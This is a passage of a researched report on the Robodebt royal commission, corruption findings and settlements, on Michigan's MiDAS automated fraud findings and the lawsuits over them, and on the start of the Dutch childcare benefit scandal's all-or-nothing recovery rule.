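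Robert had defended the scheme in interviews that year, and he told the royal commission that Cabinet solidarity obliged him to support government programmes. Holmes accepted that Robert had to support Cabinet decisions in public, but not that he had to cite debt accuracy figures he knew could not be right.

### What the royal commission concluded

A new government set up the royal commission in August 2022, and Holmes delivered her report in July 2023. She called the scheme "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal, and described dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis.

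Holmes made her most severe findings against officials. She concluded that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and kept silent. She found that Morrison, as a minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Christian Porter, who was acting minister for human services when the public criticism began, knew the scheme used averaging but never asked to see the legal advice. Keenan failed to make sure his department was acting lawfully. Holmes accepted that Marise Payne, the minister for human services in 2015, had been entitled to rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal.

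Holmes also blamed automation, calling the removal of "the human element" at the outset a key factor in the harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes her describing the system as "extremely rigid" and unable to go beyond its fixed rules. That helps explain why so many people received wrong debts so quickly in late 2016, and why the letters took no account of a claimant's mental state.

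Automation doesn't explain why the scheme lasted. Compliance officers had already greatly increased their use of averaging in 2015, before the online system existed. When the online system failed, the department hired many temporary staff to handle the resulting calls. It put a person back into the process in 2017 but kept issuing unlawful debts for more than two years. The legal advice, the tribunal decisions and the letters from staff all reached people who had the authority to act on them or could pass them to someone who had it.

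### The corruption inquiry

In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Withnell, Wilson, Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, another senior Social Services official. In April 2024 the commission decided not to investigate. After complaints, its independent inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals, and an investigation began in April 2025. A deputy commissioner held 35 days of private hearings.

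In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It also found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

It did not refer anyone for prosecution. It could make findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions from its hearings would not be admissible there.

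Morrison disputed the royal commission's findings against him, and the anti-corruption commission accepted much of his case. He told it that departments often disagreed about a proposal at first and settled their differences before it reached Cabinet. The minute he signed in February only authorised them to keep working. Ministers treated the final proposal as a guarantee from the heads of both departments that they had dealt with every issue.

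The commission added that Morrison was not a lawyer, and that the Department of Finance and others had reviewed the proposal without objecting. It reasoned that these reviewers must have understood that the savings depended on averaging. It accepted Morrison's evidence that he had not thought the two documents were inconsistent, and concluded that he therefore had no reason to ask about the difference.

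Holmes had reasoned that Morrison should have asked why the Cabinet proposal said no legislation was needed, since he knew the plan still involved averaging and had been told only weeks earlier that this would require legislation. Asking could have exposed the problem, because Wilson would have told him that Human Services had given up averaging, which Morrison knew was untrue.

Holmes asked whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister, while the anti-corruption commission asked whether he had been dishonest. They also disagreed about the facts. Holmes rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but several officials later told the commission that such a practice had existed, as a last resort after a proper search for evidence.

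That evidence is a better defence of Morrison's honesty than of his judgement. Averaging had been an exception, and he was approving its use on a very large scale. Much of the evidence about how ministers treated Cabinet proposals also came from Morrison, although two former officials supported parts of it. But if his account is right, the process encouraged everyone to assume that someone else had checked the law.

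### The harm and the cost

The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide. It also examined the death of a third man, which appeared to have resulted from a letter about a discrepancy in 2017. The department had learned in September 2015 that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but it had not put a warning on his file to mark him as vulnerable.

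Holmes was confident that there had been other such deaths. Services Australia could not say how many, and she accepted that reliable figures would be hard to collect. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families had named the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review.

Other claimants told the commission that they had considered suicide, or described years of distress and a loss of trust in government. Some department staff were badly affected too. One reported hearing several suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

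The scheme also lost money. As the government expanded it, the expected savings grew well beyond the original A$1.7 billion.

| 2014–15 to 2021–22 | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget forecasts | 4,772 |
| Estimated savings achieved | 406 |
| Estimated cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost | 565 |

These figures predate the second class action settlement, which could roughly double the net cost.

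### The two settlements

The government refunded or cancelled the debts it had based on averaging. In the first settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, it also paid about A$112 million to people it had recovered money from.

The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to sue for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew, or recklessly disregarded, that their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm. The government agreed to a new settlement before the appeal was heard.

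Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. No court has ruled on the misfeasance claim, which he acknowledged would have been hard to prove against individual officials. He thought the claim was stronger for the period after the start of 2017, when the problems were well known.

The government must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A company that helped fund the case receives A$35 million from the compensation.

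| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Debt based entirely on averaging, and the government recovered some or all of it | A$1,750 |
| Government recalculated an averaged debt and had recovered more than the new amount | A$1,750 |
| Government recalculated an averaged debt and had recovered no more than the new amount | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
| Debt based at least partly on averaging, but the government recovered nothing | A$1,000, with proof of loss |
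| Debt based on income details the person supplied after receiving a Robodebt letter | None |

Eligible claimants can ask for an individual assessment instead of the fixed payment. They can receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for certain other distress, as well as compensation for financial losses. Aggravated damages have no cap. People close to someone who died can also claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

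Only people who registered can receive compensation, a condition the first settlement did not impose. About 116,000 people registered, far fewer than the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. One objector told the court that many of those affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register. Any money left over goes back to the government.

The administrators expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. By then, more than a decade will have passed since some claimants received their debts.

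### Reforming automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automated decisions. The first was a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected by an automated decision would have a clear way to get it reviewed, departments would explain on their websites how the process worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The second was a body with the power to monitor and audit these systems, including for fairness and bias.

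Under both recommendations, the government only had to "consider" these steps, so it could accept them without creating the law or the audit body. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, and undertook to consider both steps.

The government went further with some of the other reforms. The anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the changes to the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those changes address the two deceptions the commission classed as corrupt. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, judges that the reforms protect individuals better and may help prevent system-wide failures, though they remain untested. He thinks they do little about the deeper reasons such schemes arise.

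There had been much less progress on the general law and the audit body. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that "nothing has changed" on either. It described newer automated assessments in which a claimant can appeal, but the reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then makes the decision again.

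## Michigan's MiDAS: fraud findings issued by software

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS in October 2013. Like Robodebt's software, MiDAS issued debts, but it also issued findings that claimants had deliberately lied. Until August 2015, it could take a case from the first discrepancy to a fraud finding, a fourfold penalty and a seized tax refund without an official judging whether the person had done anything wrong.

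### Why Michigan wanted the system

The agency was deep in debt after the recession, and the auditor general had criticised it for collecting too little from people who owed it money. De la Garza reported in *States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares* (2020) that the agency may have failed to recover hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud penalties between 2007 and 2010, compared with tens of millions in overpayments.

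The agency also wanted to replace a 30-year-old mainframe and cut its wage bill. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* says it hoped to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Charette, who wrote that article, puts the cost of MiDAS at $44.4 million, while de la Garza gives $47 million. FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) that the state's technology department described a system that would run without human intervention.

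Two contractors did much of the work. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, managed the project and advised the agency on catching fraud. FAST Enterprises adapted its existing tax software to handle unemployment claims. The agency wrote the decision rules as logic trees, which are fixed series of if-then steps, and FAST coded them. A federal trial judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling that sets out the evidence about how the system worked.

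CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the result was too punitive for the claimant. It suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. It also recommended averaging a claimant's earnings when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

But CSG also wanted the questionnaire to explain that it concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake. It proposed that the software only recommend a decision and that an examiner make it. An examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which would have discouraged disagreement, but a person would still have looked at the case. The agency adopted averaging, automated the decision, and left the explanations CSG had recommended out of its new questionnaire.

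### From a discrepancy to a questionnaire

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, described MiDAS's decision steps in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). At that stage of the lawsuit, the judges had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. Evidence that the trial court later examined confirmed most of the description and corrected parts of it.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers, state agencies and the federal government, going back up to six years before its launch. Any conflict between a claimant's report and an employer's could start a fraud case. The software did not check whether the employer had made a mistake, or whether the two sides honestly disagreed about why the job had ended.

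Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, drew benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer, Randstad, told the agency that she had quit voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014, ten months after her last benefit week, an examiner opened a fraud case against her.

Other cases began with averaging, as in Robodebt, but over a quarter rather than up to a year. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and truthfully report no earnings for the other eight weeks. Averaging puts $500 into every week of the quarter, so the person appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits. Robodebt turned such discrepancies into debts, and MiDAS could also treat them as evidence of lying.

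This is probably what happened to Khadija Cole, another plaintiff. The agency recorded her as earning exactly $733.45 and being overpaid $362 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June 2014. A steady salary could also have produced identical weekly figures, but the trial court accepted them as evidence of averaging.

Charette reports that MiDAS apparently relied on missing or corrupt data in some cases. He adds that the agency refused to explain exactly why the system had failed so badly, which makes it hard to separate errors caused by bad data from those caused by bad rules.

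Once a fraud case was open, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence received it in their account on the agency's website and had 10 days to answer, while people who used paper had 14. The claimants alleged in their original complaint that the agency did nothing to alert online users, but the evidence showed that it emailed people who had chosen that option. Cahoo received such an email and did not respond. She testified that she was no longer seeking benefits and sometimes deleted the agency's messages, and she argued that nothing in the email indicated it was important.

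Mail was no more reliable for people who had moved. The agency mailed Michelle Davison's questionnaire to an address in Flint where, by her account, she no longer lived. When she gave the agency a new address nearly three months later, it did not resend the questionnaire.

### How an answer became fraud

The form first asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to get benefits. It then asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered a list of answers, one of which was "I needed the money". Others were that the claimant had reported take-home pay instead of gross pay, or had not understood how to report earnings. The form did not tell people what the agency suspected them of.

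Several of these answers describe honest mistakes, but the trial court found that certain choices led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant had answered no to the first question. Someone who had lost a job could choose "I needed the money" simply to explain why they had applied. Claimants could add a written statement, but the software could not judge whether a person had meant to mislead anyone. Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* reports that in March 2020, a claimant who had made a filing mistake could still face a fraud accusation for choosing "I needed the money."

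If a claimant did not reply by the deadline, the logic tree also required a finding that they had knowingly misled the agency. The new questionnaire, unlike the earlier one, did not warn people about this. The rule was harsher than Robodebt's, since people can fail to answer for many reasons unrelated to guilt.

MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. Cahoo's finding came on 27 May 2015, more than a year after the questionnaire, as two notices with the same title and form number. In the first, the agency said she was ineligible because she had quit her job. In the second, it accused her of intentionally misleading it, without explaining why it thought so. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.

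The evidence also complicated the claim that no human took part. An employee could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire, and the computer file recorded who had done each one, using "batch" for MiDAS. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, a third plaintiff. But her file showed "batch" at each step of the decision, with the steps seconds apart and all between 8 pm and 1 am.

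In Davison's file, by contrast, employees' names appeared beside nearly every step. The contractors argued that she and others therefore had no grounds to complain about automation. The judge replied that employees had applied the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding whether an employee or the software handled the case. The agency's rule itself caused much of the harm, and MiDAS let the agency apply it to thousands of people with very little effort.

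### The penalty

A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty. According to the Eastern District of Michigan, the statutory penalty was two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether the amount reached $500. An alleged overpayment of $2,000 therefore brought a penalty of $8,000, for a total bill of $10,000 before interest.

| | Alleged overpayment | Penalty | Total before interest |
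|---|---|---|---|
| Example below $500 | $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Example above $500 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Khadija Cole's averaged wages | $4,706 | $18,824 | $23,530 |
| Patti Jo Cahoo | $7,095 | $28,380 | $35,475 |

The agency also charged 12 per cent interest. Michigan Engineering's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019) describes a man named Russell whose supposed overpayment of $4,300 grew to about $22,000 in this way. The claimants in Cahoo's case alleged that many penalties were between $10,000 and $50,000, that some exceeded $187,000, and that the agency penalised people who had applied for benefits but never received them.

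Most overpayments result from a worker or employer making an error on a form, as the benefits expert Michele Gilman explains in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. A claimant who had made such an error owed the overpayment, but if the software classed the error as fraud, the claimant owed up to five times as much.

### Taking the money

If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the claimant still did not pay, the system asked the federal and state tax authorities to hand over any tax refund. The agency could then take part of the claimant's wages. Many people learned of the accusation only at this point, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

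The agency took more than $10,000 from Russell. It collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk between May 2014 and July 2016, while its letters to her kept coming back as undeliverable.

De la Garza reports that the agency accused Justin Perry, a chef who lost his job in 2014, of fraud and fined him $10,000 while his wife, Lindsay, was 30 weeks pregnant and on bed rest. The couple phoned, wrote and repeatedly went to the agency in person, without success. They lost three years of tax refunds and their van, and in 2017 they filed for bankruptcy. That year the state withdrew the accusation and repaid them $6,000, which went to their bankruptcy lawyers. Three years later, Lindsay Perry said they still could not get a mortgage or rent a home without a guarantor.

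The penalties and interest went into a state fund. It grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. By then the state had repaid $5.4 million to people it had wrongly found guilty of fraud.

The law professor Rachael Kohl argues that a fear of fraud led Michigan to build MiDAS, and that the state ended up improperly seizing claimants' money to enlarge its own funds. The growth of those funds gave the state a financial reason to leave the system unchanged, but it doesn't prove that officials kept MiDAS running for the money. It also doesn't show how much the state took wrongly, because penalties for real fraud also added to the funds.

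The software could also err in claimants' favour. State auditors later found, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, that the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time and may have missed $840 million. The auditors blamed faulty programming. Claimants had little reason to report such errors, so they could easily go unnoticed.

### What the 93 per cent counted

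The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review of only part of the cases. Michigan Public reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The first review, in 2016, covered a little over 22,000 findings, or about 41 per cent of that total, and concluded that roughly 20,500 did not involve fraud.

The Sixth Circuit attributed the review to the state's auditor general, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) treats it as part of the agency's own work. According to the agency, the cases reviewed in 2016 were those the computer had decided alone. About 28,000 other cases, in which staff had played some part, were still under review. The 93 per cent therefore applies only to fully automatic findings,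 and multiplying it by 53,633 would be wrong.

The figures changed as the reviews continued. Charette gives later totals of 40,195 fully automatic findings, 85 per cent of them wrong, and 22,589 findings with some staff involvement, 44 per cent of them wrong. These add up to 62,784 cases, about 9,000 more than the earlier count, and he does not explain the difference. On his figures, about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent, were wrong.

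The number of people is less certain, because one person could receive several findings (Mendyk had three). Carr and de la Garza both write that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. But in 2017 the agency used the same number for everyone involved in the roughly 50,000 cases it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed. The number wrongly accused was therefore probably somewhat lower, though still in the tens of thousands.

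A person wrongly found to have committed fraud could still owe money. In 72 per cent of the findings the agency reversed in early 2017, it had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor no longer allowed. It reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. Some of the people cleared may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency could not prove it. It gave the absence of any overpayment as the reason for only 5 per cent of the reversals.

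Two of the plaintiffs in Cahoo's lawsuit, Mendyk and Cole, admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies. Mendyk agreed to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of what the agency had demanded. She later testified that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. People in bankruptcy may sign such agreements simply to end a dispute.

None of this justifies the findings, because the agency had accused people of deliberate deceit and needed evidence of it. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, so it had a strong incentive to uphold them where it could.

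Judges provided a more independent check. FOX 17 reports that, according to the auditor general, administrative law judges upheld 8 per cent of the fraud findings that reached them. They reversed, dismissed or changed the others, or sent them back to the agency. This does not give the error rate for all fraud findings, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and sending a case back does not clear the claimant. But the judges sided with the agency in 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud, more than twice the rate for fraud findings.

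### How the automatic findings ended

The agency had plenty of warning. In 2014 it opened 26,882 fraud cases, more than five times the usual number, according to de la Garza. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Lawyers who took these cases found that the state often had no evidence for its accusations.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his superiors ignored him. The judge discusses his testimony in a second ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the Eastern District of Michigan, on which claims could go to trial. It isn't clear whether Geskey gave the advice to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or to her predecessor. Geskey also admitted that he had not checked whether averaging was legal.

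In August 2015, Moffett-Massey ordered the agency to stop issuing automatic fraud findings, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. On 4 September, an official at the US Department of Labor warned her that a fraud finding required a full investigation and a chance to reply, and that an automated system could not make one. She answered that her staff had spent "countless hours" on the federal rules and had found no such limit. The department formally rejected that view in November.

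She argued in her defence that automatic decisions of this kind were new and that nobody at the agency had reason to think the rules forbade them. She also testified that, apart from occasional minor problems, MiDAS had done what the agency expected. James Harrison, a partner at FAST, similarly told de la Garza that the software had worked as the state intended and that a vendor's job did not include interpreting the law.

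Harrison's defence is self-serving, but the evidence partly supports it. MiDAS issued fraud findings when claimants did not answer a questionnaire because the agency had told FAST to program it that way. A software fault might have been easier to notice and fix. Because MiDAS was following the agency's instructions, the agency could conclude that it was working properly.

The auditor general published two critical reports in 2016, an audit of MiDAS in February and one of claimant services in April (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, *Talent and Economic Development*). The agency broadly accepted the February findings, said it had already begun most of the recommended changes, and pointed out that nobody had breached the system's security. In April, the auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better and to gather more information before finding fraud (FOX 17, *New state audit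 highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

A spokesman told Michigan Public that trained staff now investigated every case and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. Before this change, MiDAS had issued automatic findings for nearly two years.

### The lawsuits

The first federal case, Zynda v. Arwood, ended in a settlement in January 2017. The agency apologised, suspended collection on the automatic findings and agreed to review them. It reconsidered the finding against Cahoo, among others, although a month earlier it had asked the bankruptcy court not to cancel her debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. By 2020 the state had refunded more than $20 million to people affected by MiDAS, but some advocates told de la Garza that it owed far more.

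Refunds did not compensate people for losing a home or going bankrupt. In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, claimants sued agency officials and contractors for violating their right to due process, which requires the government to give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes their property. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed the due process claim to continue, reasoning that any reasonable official would have known not to cut off benefits and seize tax refunds without a proper hearing first.

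The case became much narrower once lawyers examined the files. The trial court refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. It also dismissed the claim of a fifth plaintiff, Hyon Pak, and the claims against several officials. In 2023 the appeals court gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity as well (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.). The judges noted that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal months or years before taking their money.

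The court held only that no earlier case had made clear that those notices were unlawful, and did not decide whether they were fair. The system's novelty therefore helped the officials who had run it. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

A separate case in the state courts led to compensation. Grant Bauserman had drawn benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015 without resolving the appeal. In September 2015 it looked at the information he had submitted, declared its findings "null and void" and returned his money. Bauserman had done everything the notices asked, so missed letters or ignored emails do not easily explain his case.

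Bauserman and two others sued the agency in 2015. The agency argued that they had missed a six-month deadline, and in 2017 an appeals court agreed. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed most of that decision in 2019, ruling that the six months began when the state took a person's property, which might be long after the fraud finding. Under that rule Bauserman had sued in time, but Karl Williams, another plaintiff, had not.

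The agency then argued that state law gave the plaintiffs no right to damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. The majority held that people can sue the state for violating their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. It found that ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy because they could correct a decision about benefits but could not compensate someone for the way the agency had taken their money. The dissenters thought the court should not have created such a remedy, and two of them argued that only the legislature could.

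The parties settled for $20 million, and a state court approved the agreement in January 2024. Carr puts the number of claimants at about 3,000, which works out at roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. They were a small part of the tens of thousands the agency had wrongly accused. The six-month deadline and the need to show that the state had taken property probably excluded many of the rest. According to Charette, legislators had promised six years earlier to seek $30 million for victims.

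### New law and new software

In 2017 Michigan passed a law requiring the agency to make fraud findings manually and barring it from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. The law restored the human review that MiDAS had removed, but it could not by itself make officials examine the evidence carefully.

Further changes took effect in July 2026, according to The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026). They altered how claimants can appeal and how they can ask not to repay benefits they should not have received. Claimants must now also report at least three efforts to find work each week, up from one.

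MiDAS remained in use for more than a decade after the automatic fraud findings stopped. In April 2023 the state hired Deloitte to replace it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) promised that the new system would speed up claims and help fight fraud. The agency hoped to have it running by 2025. Employers began using the first part, for tax and wage reports, on 23 February 2026, according to MICPA's *MiUI Overview* (2026).

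The agency shut down its online, phone and office services for a week in November 2026 to move claimants' records to a new system, MiUI, which fully replaced the old one on 9 November. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials want MiUI to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. That is a more modest aim than running without human intervention, but its value to claimants will depend on whether the agency treats suspected fraud cases as complicated.

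## The Dutch childcare benefit: full repayment for small errors

In the Dutch scandal, officials rather than software made most of the decisions that put families into debt. Under the rule they applied, a parent who could not prove a small part of a year's childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. From 2013, under pressure to fight fraud, officials looked for such gaps in the paperwork of parents they already suspected.

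Two official inquiries reconstructed how this happened. A government committee chaired by J.P.H. Donner, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, published an interim report, *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), and a final one, *Omzien in verwondering 2* (2020). It did not examine individual files and took most of its figures from the tax administration, which revised them several times. A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath for its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020).

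### Advances and settlement

The monthly advances are based on parents' estimates of their household income, the number of children, the hours and hourly price of care, and how much they will work. The tax administration is supposed to calculate the final amount within six months of settling the parents' income tax, but the Donner committee found that it regularly took years.

About 40 per cent of advances turn out to be too low and another 40 per cent too high. A parent who received too much has usually already spent the money, because spending it on childcare is a condition of getting it.

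In the benefit's first fifteen years, 1.5 million people received about €34.5 billion, and the administration reclaimed €4.3 billion from 1.2 million of them. Most had to return fairly small sums, but the Donner committee counted just over 90,000 people who each had to return €10,000 or more in total, about half of the reclaimed money. These figures include ordinary corrections, such as when a child received less care than the parents had claimed for.

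Parents carried nearly all the risk. They had to supply correct information and report every change, and the administration could pay without checking it. Many parents used a childminder through a childminding agency, which supervised the childminder and passed on the parents' payments. If the agency kept poor records or forgot a signature, the parent was still liable. In one case an agency wrongly claimed the benefit in a mother's name and kept the money, and the administration demanded it back from her.

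Officials also had no general power to make exceptions. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause for unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the administration had to work mechanically to pay so many benefits, and that exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament considered adding a clause but passed the law without one.

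### All-or-nothing recovery

Officials derived the all-or-nothing rule from two laws. The 2005 Childcare Act tied the benefit to the cost of care, and parents had to be able to prove that cost. Officials reasoned that if a parent could not show they had paid the full amount agreed with the provider, the care had not taken place under the agreement, so the parent was not entitled to any benefit for that year. A general law on income-related benefits made parents liable for any overpayment, and officials read it as requiring them to reclaim the full amount.

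The administration asked the courts to confirm this reading, and they upheld it until October 2019. The Tweede Kamer's committee concluded that the law had never required it.

Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €11,000, and the parents have to pay the other €1,000 themselves. They can prove that they passed on the whole benefit, but can prove only €500 of their own contribution.

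| | All-or-nothing recovery | Proportional recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Payments the parents can prove | €11,500 | €11,500 |
| Benefit they received | €11,000 | €11,000 |
| Benefit they may keep | €0 | €10,542 |
| Amount reclaimed | €11,000 | €458 |

The missing €500 is one twenty-fourth of the cost. Under the proportional rule that the government adopted in December 2019, the parents would repay the same fraction of their benefit, or about €458. Under all-or-nothing recovery, they must repay the whole benefit, 24 times as much, even though they can show that they spent €11,500 on childcare.

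In real cases, the repayment could be just as out of proportion to the error. One parent had a childcare bill of €9,589.20 for 2009 and lacked proof of payment for the last €296.20, about 3 per cent. The courts held that the administration could not take into account the costs the parent had proved they paid. Officials could overlook rounding differences, but in a case decided in 2018, a gap of €190.21 in a bill of €17,061.86 was too large to count as one.

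Parents could lose a year's benefit for reasons other than missing payments. The Donner committee lists a missing signature, a missing payslip for one month and a fault in one week's record of hours. The childminder, agency and parent all had to sign the contract and every later change to it, although the text of the law did not require signatures.

If a contract gave an hourly price of €6.50 and the annual statement gave €5.90, an internal guide told officials to conclude that the care had not followed the contract and that the parent was entitled to nothing. This applied even though the lower price would have saved the state money. Under the same guide, a parent who had paid from January to September but not from October to December lost the benefit for all twelve months.

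The rule was a response to abuse. Some relatives and friends took turns minding one another's children and claimed the benefit for it, and some providers advertised "free" childcare, where parents did not pay their own share. The administration also feared that parents would be less careful with their claims if a mistake cost them only a proportionate amount.

That is an argument for some penalty, but all-or-nothing recovery based the penalty on the size of the benefit rather than the seriousness of the mistake. The poorest parents received the largest advances, so it hit them hardest.

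In 2012, 2013 and 2014, the tax administration raised the effects of strict enforcement with the Ministry of Social Affairs, which set childcare policy. In August 2013 the ministry's own officials told Lodewijk Asscher, the minister, that full repayment seemed a very heavy punishment for parents who had not known that "free" childcare was against the rules. The Donner committee concluded that the ministry was afraid of looking soft on fraud, and that nobody had settled who would pay for a milder rule. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, questioned the rule in late 2014 but did not follow through on changing it.

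It isn't clear how many families lost a year's benefit over a small error. The administration reduced the benefit to zero for about 2,800 people a year and reclaimed an average of €5,400. But these included parents who had stopped using childcare or had never been entitled to the benefit, and the administration's records do not reliably separate them from parents who had made small errors.

### The fraud drive of 2013

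Two successive coalition governments had already promised tougher action on benefit fraud when the "Bulgarian fraud" reached the news in spring 2013. A gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and opened bank accounts for them. It then claimed benefits in their names, gave them €500 each and took them home. The gang made 1,322 false claims for rent and healthcare benefits, not childcare benefits, and received about €5.6 million.

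Politicians and journalists soon spoke of 805 fraudulent Bulgarians. In June 2014 Wiebes explained that the administration had at some point fined these people for failing to send information, and that there was no abuse. According to the Donner committee, people were by then calling almost any incorrect claim fraud.

In 2013, Frans Weekers, Wiebes's predecessor, and the head of the tax administration told benefits staff in person that fraud had to be tackled harder. That summer the administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to target "facilitators", people or businesses that organised fraud on a large scale. The team covered taxes as well as benefits, but all except five of its benefit investigations concerned childcare.

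Targeting organisers was a sensible response to a gang like the Bulgarian one, but the childcare benefit went to parents, so the administration acted against a suspected agency by checking its clients. In several cases it stopped payments to all of them at once and made each parent prove their entitlement. The Tweede Kamer's committee calls this the "80-20" approach and says the administration knowingly risked hitting honest parents, who had no way to escape it. The administration had already stopped payments to whole groups before it created the CAF team.

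In late 2013, the Ministry of Social Affairs started a project to drive bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefit of parents with faulty paperwork so that the agencies would lose income. The proposal called these parents "fraudulent", but also noted that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or records of hours. Asscher approved it, but later testified that he had not realised he was agreeing to pursue agencies through parents' finances.

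### CAF 11

The best-documented group case is CAF 11, which officials also called "Hawaii". It began after municipal health services in Rotterdam and The Hague raised concerns about a childminding agency. Investigators visited the agency and 16 of its childminders and looked through the files of about ten parents.

They had some reason for suspicion. They found missing contracts, childminders with no children present, and uniform time sheets, including entries for 29 February in a non-leap year. Although these findings concerned only a few of the parents, the case passed in spring 2014 to a team in the benefits department, which was told to stop current payments and check the agency's clients for 2012, 2013 and 2014.

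Published counts of the parents differ because they cover different groups. The National Ombudsman counted 232 parents whose payments had stopped in 2014 and whose objections were still open when he reported in 2017. An internal evaluation counted 317, including some who had never received a letter. The Donner committee settled on 302 parents, with 790 annual claims between them.

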